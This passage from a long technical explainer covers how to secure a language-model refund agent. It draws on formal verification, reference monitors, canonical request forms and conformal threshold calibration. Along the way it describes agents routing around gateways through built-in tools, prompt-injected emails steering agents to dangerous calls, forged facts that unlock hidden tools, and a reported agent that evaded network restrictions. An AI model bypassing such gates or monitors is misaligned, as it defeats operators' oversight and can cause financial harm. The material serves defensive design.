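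The disclosure result is an instance of what the paper calls the *authorization cut*. This theorem divides a system's states into *N*, those without a valid authorisation token, and *A*, those with one. The system starts in *N*, and disclosure can happen only in *A*. If no action available to the classifier or the policy engine can move the system from *N* to *A*, the probability that either of them reaches disclosure is zero.

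The proof is another induction. A path with no steps is in *N*. If a path is in *N* after some number of steps, the next step can't leave it, so every longer path stays in *N* too. Disclosure is in *A*, so no such path reaches it. The proof assumes that no single step on such a path leaves *N*, and the engineers still have to establish this for the real system. A bug that let the classifier write its own token would make the assumption false. Eslamimehr also excludes some attacks from the threat model, including tricking an authorised person.

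**Satisfiability solving.** A *satisfiability solver* searches for values that make a formula true. SMT solvers, a common extension, can handle numbers and text as well as true-or-false values. To check the refund gate, an engineer translates the decision code into a formula and uses the solver to search for an input that would make the code release a refund without a valid score below 0.20. If the solver proves that none exists, the result covers every input without testing them one by one. If the shop had added a rule that pays refunds under $20 while the classifier is down, the solver could report a $15 refund with no score as a violation.

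This check covers only one decision, so it would miss the edit fault, in which the comparison is correct. A solver can still help with the induction if the engineer asks it to find, for each transition, a state that satisfies the stronger condition but no longer does after the transition. It would find one for the edit transition.

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle/HOL, checks every step of a proof that someone has written. The proof can cover any number of refunds because it is written for an arbitrary number instead of case by case. The reader still has to know which assumptions the proof depends on. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* includes an audit that checks that its Lean proofs are complete and lists the axioms they use.

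### From the model to the running code

None of these results covers the shop's running gate if the model and the code differ. A programmer might write "at most 0.20" instead of "below 0.20", or keep using a stored score after the request has changed. The proof about the model would still be valid, but the gate would pay refunds it should have stopped.

Engineers can narrow the gap between the model and the code by proving properties of the code itself, by generating the code from a verified definition, or by running the code and the model on the same inputs and comparing the results. The last method, *differential testing*, is the weakest because it covers only the inputs tested, but it lets engineers write the production code in any language. *AgentRFC* also replays the counterexample traces that TLC finds against live software, which shows whether a fault in the model is also a fault in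 the product.

### Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for access rules, developed at Amazon Web Services (AWS). An application sends the Cedar engine a request, and the engine allows it if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. With scores stored as whole hundredths, the refund rule could be:

`permit(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource) when { context.score >= 0 && context.score < 20 };`

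*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers combined proof with testing. They modelled the decision engine in Lean and proved that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy, that the engine denies any request no policy permits, that the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision, and that the modelled functions always finish. Customers run a separate engine written in Rust, which the developers test against the Lean model. They modelled and tested two components this way, the decision engine and the *validator*, which checks policies for type errors. Together, these components take up about 11,600 lines of Rust.

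The default denial protects the shop if a score is missing. Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error, so the permit policy above has no effect and the engine denies the refund. The shop could instead have written a broad permit policy and a separate policy that forbids scores of 20 or more. A missing score would then disable the forbid policy and leave the broad permission in force. The validator is meant to prevent such errors. Disselkoen and colleagues proved that a policy it accepts never causes a type error, as long as requests have the form that the shop declared.

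The proofs and the tests found different bugs. While writing the model and the proofs, the developers found four bugs in the validator, including one that could make it run forever. Random testing had missed that bug because the inputs that cause it are rare. Testing, which runs for six hours a day on each property and generates millions of inputs for most of them, found 21 other bugs. In one case, the Rust code accepted an internet address format that the model rejected. In another, the mistake was in the model, so a mismatch doesn't by itself show which version is wrong.

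Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that testing missed, all of which the developers have fixed. One was in the Rust code that checks whether an item belongs to a group, a check that policies use to decide who has access. The developers considered closing the gap completely, either by proving the Rust code correct or by generating code from Lean. In 2024 they judged that the tools for proving Rust code correct weren't yet adequate, and that the generated code would be hard to debug and maintain.

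These details matter because descriptions of Cedar are often less precise. Cedar has since joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure projects. InfoQ's *Cedar Joins CNCF Sandbox* (2026) claims that combining proof and testing "ensures that the policy engine behaves exactly as intended". CNCF more accurately describes the work as a verified specification and an implementation tested against it.

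A correct engine can still apply a bad policy. Cedar therefore has analysis tools that translate policies into formulas for an SMT solver. In an example from AWS, the question is whether a policy could ever let someone other than the owner view a resource. The shop could ask whether its policy would allow any well-formed request with a score of 20 or more.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves in Lean that such analyses are sound and complete, meaning that if they report that no such request exists, none does, and any counterexample they return is genuine. The proof does not cover the solver, so the result assumes that the solver works correctly. On eight sample applications, the median question took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, and the tool found possible mistakes in three of the applications.

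Torlak records 158 hours on the Lean model and 505 on the proofs. An earlier attempt with another tool had produced about 8,000 lines of fragile, hard-to-maintain proof that covered only part of Cedar. The new structure made further work faster. Five analyses took one working day to write and prove. When Cedar later gained dates and times, adding them to the Lean model of the language took 26 days, and extending the analysis framework to cover them took eight. AWS runs a Rust version of the analyses in production and tests it daily against the Lean version, so a gap between model and code remains here too.

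### Formally verified monitors

Rules such as "a manager approved this refund within the last ten minutes" need a monitor that keeps a record of past events, which is harder to program correctly than a single comparison. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues used Isabelle/HOL to prove that a monitor for this logic gives the right answers, and generated a working program from the verified definition. They compared other monitors with this program and found discrepancies.

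In *Formalization of an Optimized Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* (2020), Dardinier, Heimes and colleagues extended the work to a richer language that includes counts and sums. They proved that their monitor correctly decides whether a policy holds at every point in a stream of time-stamped events. The shop could use such a language to limit the total it refunds to one customer in a day.

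Sometimes checking an answer is easier than verifying the program that produced it, as in Sha's sorting example. WhyMon, an unverified monitor, gives a proof with each verdict. *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* describes a verified program that checks these proofs. If WhyMon makes a mistake, the checker should reject the proof, and a gate using both programs could then refuse the refund. In February 2025, the checker's developers extended it to rules with regular expressions, which describe patterns of events.

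*Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* extends the guarantee to machine code. Its monitors check the behaviour of physical systems and calculate with real numbers, which computers can only approximate. The method replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it, then translates the monitor into machine code and proves the translation correct. The researchers tested the result on a small ground robot. A refund gate built this way would refuse a refund if the range for its score reached 0.20.

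*Agenra* (2026) applies the second method, running verified definitions directly, to language-model agents. Before an agent's tool runs, a Python program passes the call to Lean functions, which check it and use up any approval or quota it needs. The developers proved properties of these same functions. The guarantee still depends on the Python program, the behaviour of outside tools and the judgments of the scanners that inspect content. The monitor can check that an approval exists, but not whether the reviewer was right to give it.

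### What remains unproved about the score

A proof that extended from the refund rule to the machine code would still leave these claims open:

- The score rises with the danger of the refund.
- The threshold of 0.20 gives an acceptable rate of false admissions and false refusals.
- The score came from the shop's classifier, and nobody changed it on the way to the gate.
- The classifier had every relevant fact. In the model, "current" refers only to the amount and card.
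- A lower score on a second attempt, which the model accepts, reflects a lower risk.
- A score of 0.07 means the same thing after the shop retrains the classifier or its customers change their behaviour.
- A thief can't find a wording that brings a fraudulent refund below 0.20.

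## Making sure every action passes the gate

The proof about the refund gate covers every run of the model, and in the model money can move only through the release transition. If the shop's agent can also pay through another program, the real system has a transition that the model lacks. The gate still applies its rule correctly to every request it receives, but the agent can send refunds that would have scored 0.31 through the other program.

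An agent can easily bypass a gate if it has other tools that can perform the same action. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls from a separate machine. In tests, Kodathala connected the gateway to two agent runtimes but left their built-in command, file and web tools on. The models used those tools to perform the sensitive action and never called the gateway.

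A verified gate has the same weakness. *Agenra* runs verified Lean functions before each tool call, but its proofs assume that every relevant send and write passes through the monitor. The Python mechanism that separates the agent from the monitor doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code, so the proofs don't cover an agent that can run its own code in the same process.

### Three demands on a reference monitor

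Security engineers call a component that checks every access to a protected resource a *reference monitor*. *Causality Laundering* (2026), which describes one for tool calls, lists the three classical demands on it: the system always invokes it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is simple enough to verify. The shop can turn each demand into a statement that a reviewer can check:

| Demand | Statement about the refund agent | How to check it |
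|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Only the gate holds a credential that the payment service accepts, and no other tool open to the agent gives money away | List every credential and tool, then try to pay from the agent's machine without the gate |
| Protected from tampering | No account the agent can use may change the gate's code, threshold, classifier or log, or grant permission to do so | Read the permission lists and attempt each change |
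| Small enough to verify | Proofs or tests cover all the code between receiving a request and ordering the payment | List that code and mark what each proof covers |

The monitor in *Causality Laundering* runs in a separate process as the only link between the model and its tools. The claim that it receives every call holds only if the installation gives the model no other path to those tools. Somebody has to check each installation for other paths, because the monitor's code can't rule them out.

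"Always" also means more than one check per session. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) requires a check on every access attempt, not just the first. *AgentBouncer* (2026) meets this requirement only in part. It intercepts the requests that a running tool makes to the operating system, and a language model decides those that no preset profile covers. To save time, the system reuses each decision for the rest of the run, and the model can extend a permission from one file to everything in a folder that contains it. The monitor still intercepts later requests covered by that permission, but allows them without a new decision. The language model is also far too large to verify.

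### A second route to the same effect

A reviewer looking for bypasses should list every way value can leave the system, then check whether anything the agent can run has access to any of them. In the shop, value can leave through the payment service's web console, store credit, discount codes, replacement orders and the staff account.

As a design rule, the gate should hold the credentials. Kodathala ranks three measures. The weakest is a program that checks the runtime's configuration and fails it if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's. The next is a locked network whose only exit from the agent's machine leads to the gateway. The strongest keeps credentials only on the gateway, which inserts them into a call after authorising it, so an agent that finds another exit has none to use. Where agents must carry some credential, the broker in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) ties each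 one to a single agent's identity, so a stolen credential is useless under any other identity.

In 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had reached an outside service despite network restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Because network locks can fail, the shop should both lock the network and keep the credentials on the gate.

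It can also look for bypasses afterwards. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* proposes comparing *D*, the changes that someone observes in the world, with *S*, the changes that the gate's log records as approved and carried out:

`D = S`

Each night, the shop could compare the payment service's statement with the gate's log, matching each change by operation and target and counting repeats. A payment that appears only in the statement bypassed the gate, and one that appears only in the log was never made.

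The paper tests this check with simulated agents working on small collections of files. Of 27,000 runs, 5,400 were clean. Each of the others contained one of four planted faults: a change made outside the gate, a forged log entry, an approved action that silently did nothing, or an action on the wrong target. The check caught every fault and raised no false alarms. This follows from the definition because each planted fault makes *D* and *S* differ. The test confirms that the program computes the comparison correctly, but not that a real shop observes every change. For example, store credit doesn't appear on a payment service's statement. The comparison also ignores content, so a $480 payment on a refund approved for $48 would match unless the shop compares amounts too.

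### A difference between what the gate reads and what runs

Suppose a request contains the field "amount" twice, first as 48 and then as 480. Some programs keep the first value and others keep the last. If the gate keeps the first and the payment service keeps the last, the classifier scores a $48 refund but the customer receives $480. A check for bypasses would not detect the mismatch, because the request passed through the gate.

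The remedy is to convert every request into one *canonical form*, base the decision on that form, and execute only that form. *Faramesh* (2026) gives the example of two requests to put a payments service into production. One has the tool name "deploy", the other has the action "release", and their field names all differ, but both convert to the same operation, resource and parameters. *CAVA* (2026) explains that a gate needs this because a decision that applies only to a particular text may not cover a different text with the same effect.

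The conversion has to satisfy two conditions:

`same effect → same canonical form`

`same canonical form → same effect`

Two texts should get the same form exactly when they have the same effect. Otherwise, a rule written for one form can miss a text with the same effect but a different form, or a decision about one text also covers a text with a different effect. For a refund, the form could consist of an order number, an amount in cents, a currency and a card identifier, and an engineer could prove that the requirement holds for those four fields. A general command line has no such short list of fields, because the effect of a command depends on the machine that runs it.

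The gate must then execute what it checked. The gateway by Kodathala and colleagues stores the canonical call and runs only the stored version. In *Agenra*, the agent refers to the values inside a call by name and the monitor fetches the stored values itself, so the agent can't have a public summary checked and then send a private report.

Even a correct canonical form describes only the call, not what the tool does internally. A program named "refund" might also copy customer records to another server. *AgentBouncer* places its check at the operating system for this reason, and *Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor at the host's input and output, where it sees events in both directions. But if the refund program encrypts its messages, a $48 refund and a $480 refund look the same at that level. The shop therefore needs both the check at the tool interface, to control amounts, and one at the operating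 system, to catch side effects.

### Change between check and use

In the model of the refund gate, an agent could edit a scored request before the gate released it. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies such flaws in language-model agents, which may check something in one tool call and act on it several calls later. It tries three remedies: rewriting the prompt so that the agent plans fewer risky sequences, monitoring for vulnerable pairs of check and use calls, and combining each such pair into one tool.

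*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that on 66 tasks the three remedies together reduced the rate of these flaws in executed runs from 12 to 8 per cent. The modest improvement makes sense, because GPT-4o decided which pairs of calls were vulnerable and the agent still made the plans. The review also cites a study that found the same flaw in ten open-source browser agents. It arises there because a web page can change after the agent plans a click but before it clicks.

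A gate can do better by tying each score or approval to a *hash* of the canonical form. A hash is a short code computed from data, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two different requests with the same code. The gate computes the hash when the classifier scores the request. Just before paying, it computes the hash again from the data it is about to send and refuses if the hashes differ. Changing $48 to $480 changes the hash, so the old score no longer applies.

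The hash detects changes only in the data it includes, so it wouldn't show that the customer had already received a refund by telephone. *Beyond Approved Actions*, which also ties approval to the state of the task, allows each approval to be used for only one execution. If the system crashes after claiming an approval, that approval can't be used again. *Agenra* likewise counts an attempt toward the agent's quota before the tool runs, even if the tool then fails. Both designs prevent a second payment on the same approval, but a customer may have to wait for a new approval even though no money has moved.

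### Settings that the agent can change

An agent that can't edit the threshold file may still open the gate by restarting it with different options, replacing the classifier, or adding itself to the group allowed to do either. The reviewer has to follow permissions through several steps. If the agent can change an account that can change the threshold, the agent can change the threshold too.

The gate should be administered separately from the agent it controls. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) applies this rule to Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a cluster of machines. A policy outside the agent rejects any attempt by the agent to change the components that control the cluster or the area where agents run. The policy recognises agents by a prefix in their account names, so a reviewer must also confirm that no agent can obtain an account without that prefix.

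Some settings may have to vary from one agent to another. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) handles this with two levels of policy. The data owner sets a ceiling, and the policy for a particular agent can only make it stricter. If the shop's ceiling is 0.20, a department manager could set 0.10 for the department's agent but not 0.30.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* goes further and forbids any option, environment variable or operator override that turns the gate off. It also requires the system to lock its policies before it reads any outside content. The ban on overrides stops a hurried employee from disabling the gate, but it makes the gate's failures more disruptive. The gateway in *Bounded Agents* (2026) refuses every action when it can't reach its stored records, so anyone who can take those records offline can stop all refunds. If the shop then lets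 staff issue refunds from a shared account that bypasses the gate, it must keep that account's credential away from the agent.

### Results from gates at the tool interface

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios. The models that faced all eight each refused between 38 and 100 per cent of them. With the gateway's policy applied, no attack reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that this is unsurprising, because the policy denied the tools the attacks were trying to reach. The result is still useful because it was the same for every model, so the shop could change models without changing what the gate blocks.

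In a test on a simulated bank, a gateway that allowed payments only to known payees blocked all seven calls that served the attacker. However, neither of the two models completed an attack even without the gateway, so it had little left to prevent. The gateway also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and when there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 100 to 80 per cent.

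Checking a payee against a list of known payees doesn't establish that it is the right one for the task. A refund might go to a card that is in the shop's records but belongs to another customer. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe a layer that checks each sensitive value in a call against the user's request and also checks where the value came from. Of 200 constructed attacks, 50.5 per cent succeeded when only the origin of values was checked, and 12.0 per cent succeeded under the combined check. All the attacks that got past the combined check changed the content of a message or file. In 50 attacks that used trusted but unauthorised values, the origin check stopped none and the combined check stopped all 50. A stricter design modelled on CaMeL, which tracks how data flow through an agent's plan, also stopped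 all 50 but rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks.

The test supplied the correct intent for every request, along with correct labels for injected text. A deployed system would have to infer the user's intent from the conversation, so its results would depend on how well it did that.

### Withholding a tool until a condition holds

The shop could hide the refund tool until its own records confirm the order and the return, instead of judging each refund request when it arrives. Iyer and Babu (2026) study this approach in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. In their system, each tool has a risk level and a list of required facts, and a risky tool stays hidden until those facts are established. Sending an email, for example, requires a confirmed recipient. If a fact is missing, the system offers a tool that can establish it. If no trusted tool can, the system stops and asks for a person.

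One experiment compared a system that can withhold risky tools with a filter that shows only the tools needed for the next step but ignores risk. Seven language models each faced 240 attacks per method, in which an email or file contained an instruction to use a dangerous tool. The models made the dangerous call in 25 per cent of attacks with the plain filter and in none when the system withheld the tool. They completed all the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool under both methods, but the withholding system processed about 17 per cent more text per task.

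The 25 per cent comes from the benchmark's design. In 20 of its 80 tasks, the shortest path to the goal used a dangerous tool too early, and the plain filter exposed the tool in exactly those tasks. The test also forced the models to choose a tool wherever the hosting service allowed this, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a model would obey such an instruction in ordinary use. The zero is better supported, because a model can't call a tool that the server won't run for it.

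That argument holds only under two conditions, both of which a reviewer can check. The server must reject a call to a hidden tool even if the agent guesses its name, and no tool that copies outside text may set one of the required facts. If a customer's email could set "return received" to true, it could make the refund tool visible to the agent. Iyer and Babu found that the defence collapsed when attackers could forge these facts through injected text. Their method also doesn't check the details of a call once the tool is visible, so the refund gate would still have to check the amount and the card.

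### What a proof of isolation assumes

All these designs depend on a barrier between the agent and the gate. If both run on one machine, the operating system provides that barrier. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* points out that ordinary containers, the usual way to separate programs on a server, share the operating system's core, or *kernel*, so a single kernel flaw can let a program escape its container.

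seL4 is a small kernel with machine-checked proofs that it keeps programs apart. In its verified configurations, the C code does what its specification requires. Some configurations also have proofs of *integrity*, which means that a program can't change another's data without authorisation, and of *confidentiality*, which means that it can't learn another's data without authorisation. The refund gate needs both. Integrity protects the threshold, and confidentiality protects the payment credential, which would give the agent a second route if it leaked.

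Such proofs take a lot of work even for a small program. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that the proof about information flow covered 8,830 lines of C, was 27,756 lines long and took about 51 person-months. That proof built on an earlier one that the kernel was correct.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted. The hardware must work as the model describes, and nobody may have tampered with it. About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors must be correct, as must about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Devices that can write to memory directly must be absent or well behaved, because a faulty network card could otherwise overwrite the kernel. NICTA (2013), the institute that developed the kernel, gave stricter conditions for the information-flow proof: direct memory access by devices switched off,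 no interrupts from devices, and fixed channels between the separated parts. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration yet covers the hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach.

The confidentiality proof doesn't cover *timing channels*, through which one program learns about another from how long operations take. Sison's *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* described verifying a defence against them as still in progress in June 2026. If the agent and the gate share a processor, the proof therefore doesn't rule out that the agent could learn something about the credential from timing. Running the gate on a separate machine, as Kodathala does, avoids this sharing but makes the network part of the barrier.

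The kernel also enforces whatever permissions the shop gives it. The integrity theorem requires that isolated programs have no write access to each other. If an engineer gives the agent write access to the gate's memory, the kernel will correctly let the agent change the threshold. Some configurations include a verified program that sets up permissions from a written description, to reduce such mistakes. A person still has to make sure the description is right.

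The seL4 project reports no functional defects in the kernel's verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. Over the same period, it found defects in unverified configurations, such as those for multicore processors, and small defects in every class of code that the proofs assume is correct. A team that runs its gate on seL4 should therefore first check that its processor and settings match a verified configuration.

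## Choosing a threshold with a known error rate

The threshold of 0.20 has no meaning until the shop counts how many harmful refunds score below it. If the shop's engineers replaced every risk score with its square, the classifier would still rank refunds in the same order, but a refund that had scored 0.40 would now score 0.16 and pass the gate. The shop can read a score of 0.20 as a 20 per cent chance of fraud only if someone has checked that about a fifth of the refunds with that score are fraudulent.

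### Deriving 0.20 from past refunds

Suppose staff have confirmed 999 past refunds as harmful, and the engineers used none of them to train the classifier. The shop wants the gate to release at most 1 per cent of harmful refunds. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a method for choosing the threshold. If *n* is the number of harmful calibration cases, *k* the number that score below the threshold, and α the target, the shop takes the highest threshold for which:

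`(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α`

With 999 cases and a target of 1 per cent, *k* can be at most 9, because (9 + 1)/1000 is 1 per cent. The shop therefore sorts the 999 scores and sets the threshold equal to the tenth lowest, for example 0.20.

This works because, under exchangeability, the next harmful refund's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the 999 calibration scores. It falls below the tenth-lowest calibration score only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, which happens with probability 10/1000. Ties can only reduce this probability. With fewer than 99 harmful calibration cases, no threshold meets the formula for a 1 per cent target, even if none of those cases scores below it.

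The method also requires any trained model to stay fixed, as *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states, so retraining the classifier means calibrating again. The error rate must be monotone too, which here means that raising the threshold never lowers it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof uses monotonicity to guarantee that the threshold chosen without the new case is at least as strict as the one the shop would choose with all 1,000 cases.

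The false admission rate is monotone because a higher threshold releases every refund that a lower one did. But raising the threshold can lower the share of *paid* refunds that are harmful, for example by releasing 300 more harmless refunds and no more harmful ones, so that share is not monotone. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that without monotonicity the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. A shop that wants to limit the harmful share of paid refunds therefore needs a different method.

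### Holding the limit with 95 per cent confidence

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that the 1 per cent is an average over both the new case and the calibration data. But the shop has only one calibration set, and it applies the resulting threshold to every later refund. If the harmful cases in that set happened to score unusually high, the threshold is too lenient for as long as the shop uses it. When the cases are independent draws from one population, the true false admission rate exceeds 1 per cent for about 46 per cent of possible calibration sets.

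A shop that wants 95 per cent confidence in its own threshold has to allow fewer harmful cases below it. If 1 per cent of all harmful cases scored below the threshold, about ten of the 999 would do so on average. The chance of finding four or fewer would be 2.9 per cent, and the chance of five or fewer would be 6.7 per cent. Only the first is under 5 per cent, so the shop can allow four and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest harmful score, which might be 0.14. This guarantee requires at least 299 harmful cases, compared with 99 for one that holds on average.

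The shop may also want to try several thresholds and keep the best. If it tests 20 of them at the 5 per cent level, each test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. It could divide the 5 per cent by 20, but it could then allow only one harmful case below the threshold. *Learn then Test* (2021) describes a less costly method, the *fixed-sequence test*. The shop lists the thresholds in order before it looks at the outcomes, tests each one at the full 5 per cent, and stops at the first failure:

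| Threshold | Harmful cases below it | Chance of so few if the true rate is 1% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.004% | pass |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.27% | pass |
| 0.15 | 5 | 6.7% | fail, stop |
| 0.20 | 9 | – | not tested |

The shop uses 0.10, the last threshold to pass. If it had listed every hundredth, it would have reached 0.14. The tests need no correction for multiple testing because a bad threshold can pass only if the first bad one in the list passes, and the probability of that is at most 5 per cent.

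This argument doesn't require a monotone error rate, so it also covers rules with two settings. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) use it in *CARE* to find important content that a language model left out of a medical summary. Their system shows the clinician a source sentence only if one score rates it as important and another rates it as missing. They test 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, and warn that calibrating one threshold and then adding a second can break the guarantee. The shop would make this mistake if it calibrated a threshold of 0.20 and later decided to hold only refunds that also exceed $50. Harmful refunds under $50 would then pass at any score.

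In tests on five sets of medical and biomedical documents, with a target of 15 per cent, the system failed to show an average of 2.0 to 10.4 per cent of a document's omissions, depending on the set. But on the three sets with the longest documents, it had to show clinicians 62 to 72 per cent of the source sentences. The guarantee also applies to errors as labelled by GPT-5, which agreed with clinicians on omissions slightly less well than two clinicians agreed with each other.

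### From rates to daily counts

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refunds a day, of which 0.5 per cent are harmful, and 4 per cent of the harmless ones score 0.20 or above. If the gate releases 1 per cent of the harmful ones, a typical day looks like this:

| | Released | Held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.5 | 49.5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 9,552 | 398 | 9,950 |

The shop pays one harmful refund every two days. It holds about 447 refunds a day, and reviewing them at three minutes each takes about 22 hours of staff time. The gate catches 99 per cent of harmful refunds, but only 11 per cent of the refunds it holds are harmful, because harmless refunds are so much more common. If 7 per cent of harmless refunds score 0.14 or above, the stricter threshold would hold about 300 more harmless refunds a day.

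The number of harmful refunds paid depends on the base rate, which the calibration doesn't control. If fraud increased tenfold and the new cases scored like the old ones, the gate would still release only 1 per cent of harmful refunds, but the shop would pay five of them a day.

The guarantee doesn't limit false refusals either, so a gate with a poor classifier can satisfy it and still be useless. If the classifier returned random numbers between 0 and 1, the tenth-lowest harmful score would be about 0.01. The gate would keep its 1 per cent limit by holding about 99 per cent of all refunds.

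### What the guarantee covers

With a threshold of 0.20, a harmful refund from the same population as the calibration cases has at most a 1 per cent chance of being released, on average over calibration sets. The chance that a particular released refund is harmful is a different figure, about 1 in 19,000 on average in the example. The 1 per cent limit also doesn't distinguish between a refund that scored 0.02 and one that scored 0.19.

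The guarantee also doesn't apply to each subgroup. If 10 per cent of harmful refunds come from new accounts and all the false admissions are among them, the gate can release 10 per cent of the harmful refunds from new accounts and still meet its overall limit. Bedi and colleagues state that their guarantees have the same limitation. The shop could calibrate new accounts separately, but it would need at least 99 harmful cases from them.

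The calibration cases must also represent all harmful refunds, which is difficult once a gate is running. Payments that banks later reported as fraud all scored below the old threshold, while refunds that staff stopped all scored at or above it, so neither source is representative. Staff could avoid both problems by investigating every refund for a period. At a base rate of 0.5 per cent, finding 999 harmful cases means investigating about 200,000 refunds, or 20 days' worth.

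### Results on language-model outputs

These methods have performed well when the test cases resembled the calibration cases. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that reads a language model's output as it appears and raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a threshold. They tested it on mathematical problems solved by two models, conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, and a set of single exchanges labelled for harm. Calibrating with conformal risk control or a high-confidence bound kept false alarms within the chosen limits on all of them. A more complicated monitor, which uses a separately trained statistical model for each step of the output, exceeded its limit at two of the strictest settings.

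How much the monitor caught depended on the score it used. It caught nearly all the harmful outputs in the single exchanges, where the classifier had been trained for that task, but fewer than 80 per cent in the conversations, where it hadn't. On the mathematical problems, the researchers also tried using the model's own confidence in its words as the score, which requires no second model. At a false alarm rate near 30 per cent, the monitor caught about half of the wrong answers with that score and over 90 per cent with a dedicated checking model.

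These experiments mainly limit false alarms, the equivalent of false refusals. In a further test on the mathematical problems, Schirmer and colleagues limited missed detections instead, as the refund gate does. Missed detections stayed within the limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms, more so for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90 per cent of the problems, than for a Mistral model that solved 26 per cent.

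Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, asks when a limit is achievable at all. Here a system releases a model's answer if a reliability score is high enough, and the target is the error rate among *released* answers. Let μ be the error rate if the system released everything, and *a* the share it withholds. Even if every withheld answer were wrong, the errors would have to satisfy:

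`μ ≤ α(1 − a) + a`, so `a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)`

For example, a model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24 per cent when identifying names in news text. To reduce the error rate among released answers to 10 per cent, any method must withhold at least 15.6 per cent of all answers. For a set of factual questions with an average error rate of 80 per cent, the minimum is 78 per cent. At the refund gate, however, only 0.5 per cent of refunds are harmful, so the shop could meet a limit of 1 per cent harmful among paid refunds by paying every refund. Its target therefore limits the share of harmful refunds that the gate releases.

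Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error target, with six models and targets of up to 20 per cent. The error rate among released answers needn't be monotone in the threshold, so Kotte tested thresholds in a fixed sequence, at 90 per cent confidence. The simplest statistical bound certified a threshold in 51 combinations, and one that accounts for variance did so in 72. A betting method certified the most, 80 combinations, or 11 per cent. It treats each calibration case as a bet against the claim that the error rate is too high, and accepts a threshold if the bettor's money grows tenfold. If the claim were true, the chance of that would be at most 10 per cent.

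In the main test, none of the certified thresholds exceeded its target on new data. Most combinations without a certificate involved tasks where the model made too many errors. Kotte points out that the tasks most in need of a guarantee are therefore the hardest to certify.

### When the cases change

Kotte also calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another of the same kind, such as names in news text and then names in social media posts. In 14 of 16 such transfers, the error rate among released answers exceeded the 10 per cent target. The models' error rates on the new data were 40 to 84 per cent, so no threshold could have met the target without withholding a large share of the answers.

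One response is to let the threshold move as results come in. For the refund gate, the rule would be:

`new threshold = old threshold + γ × (α − loss)`

The loss is 1 if the gate has just paid a harmful refund and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. Adding up all the changes over *T* refunds gives:

`average loss = α − (final threshold − first threshold) / (γT)`

As long as the threshold stays between 0 and 1, the last term shrinks as *T* grows, so the average loss approaches α even if the population changes. This does not limit the loss on any particular day. The shop's target of half a harmful refund a day is 0.005 per cent of all refunds. With γ at 0.01, each harmful payment lowers the threshold by about 0.01, which takes two days of refunds to reverse. If the shop paid 20 harmful refunds in one morning, the threshold would fall from 0.20 to about 0, and the gate would hold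 nearly everything at first and take about 40 days to recover. The average over those 40 days would be on target, although all the losses came in the first few hours.

The rule also requires each outcome promptly, but the shop may not find out about a fraud until weeks later, and it finds out only about refunds it paid. Kotte proves that if a system receives outcomes only for what it releases, and the population can change in any way, no method that ever releases anything can guarantee its error rate. A monitor that was also given the correct answers for withheld cases stayed within the target in all 16 transfers by withholding whatever it couldn't certify.

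Kotte found that the adaptive rule also failed in 14 of the 16 transfers. That result is weaker evidence than the proof, because the rule as printed makes release harder after good results and easier after bad ones, the reverse of what a gate should do.

The other response is to recalibrate. Eslamimehr's SAGE design treats the conformal guarantee as suspended when the population shifts, until someone has measured the change. But fresh harmful cases are slow to collect. If staff fully investigated a random 1 per cent of the shop's refunds, they would find one harmful case every two days, so finding 99 would take about 200 days and finding 999 would take more than five years. The shop must choose between a large calibration set that may be out of date and a recent one that permits only a very strict threshold. A sudden change in the share of refunds scoring 0.20 or above is a useful early warning,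 but new frauds that score low would hardly change that share.

### Scores that estimate a probability

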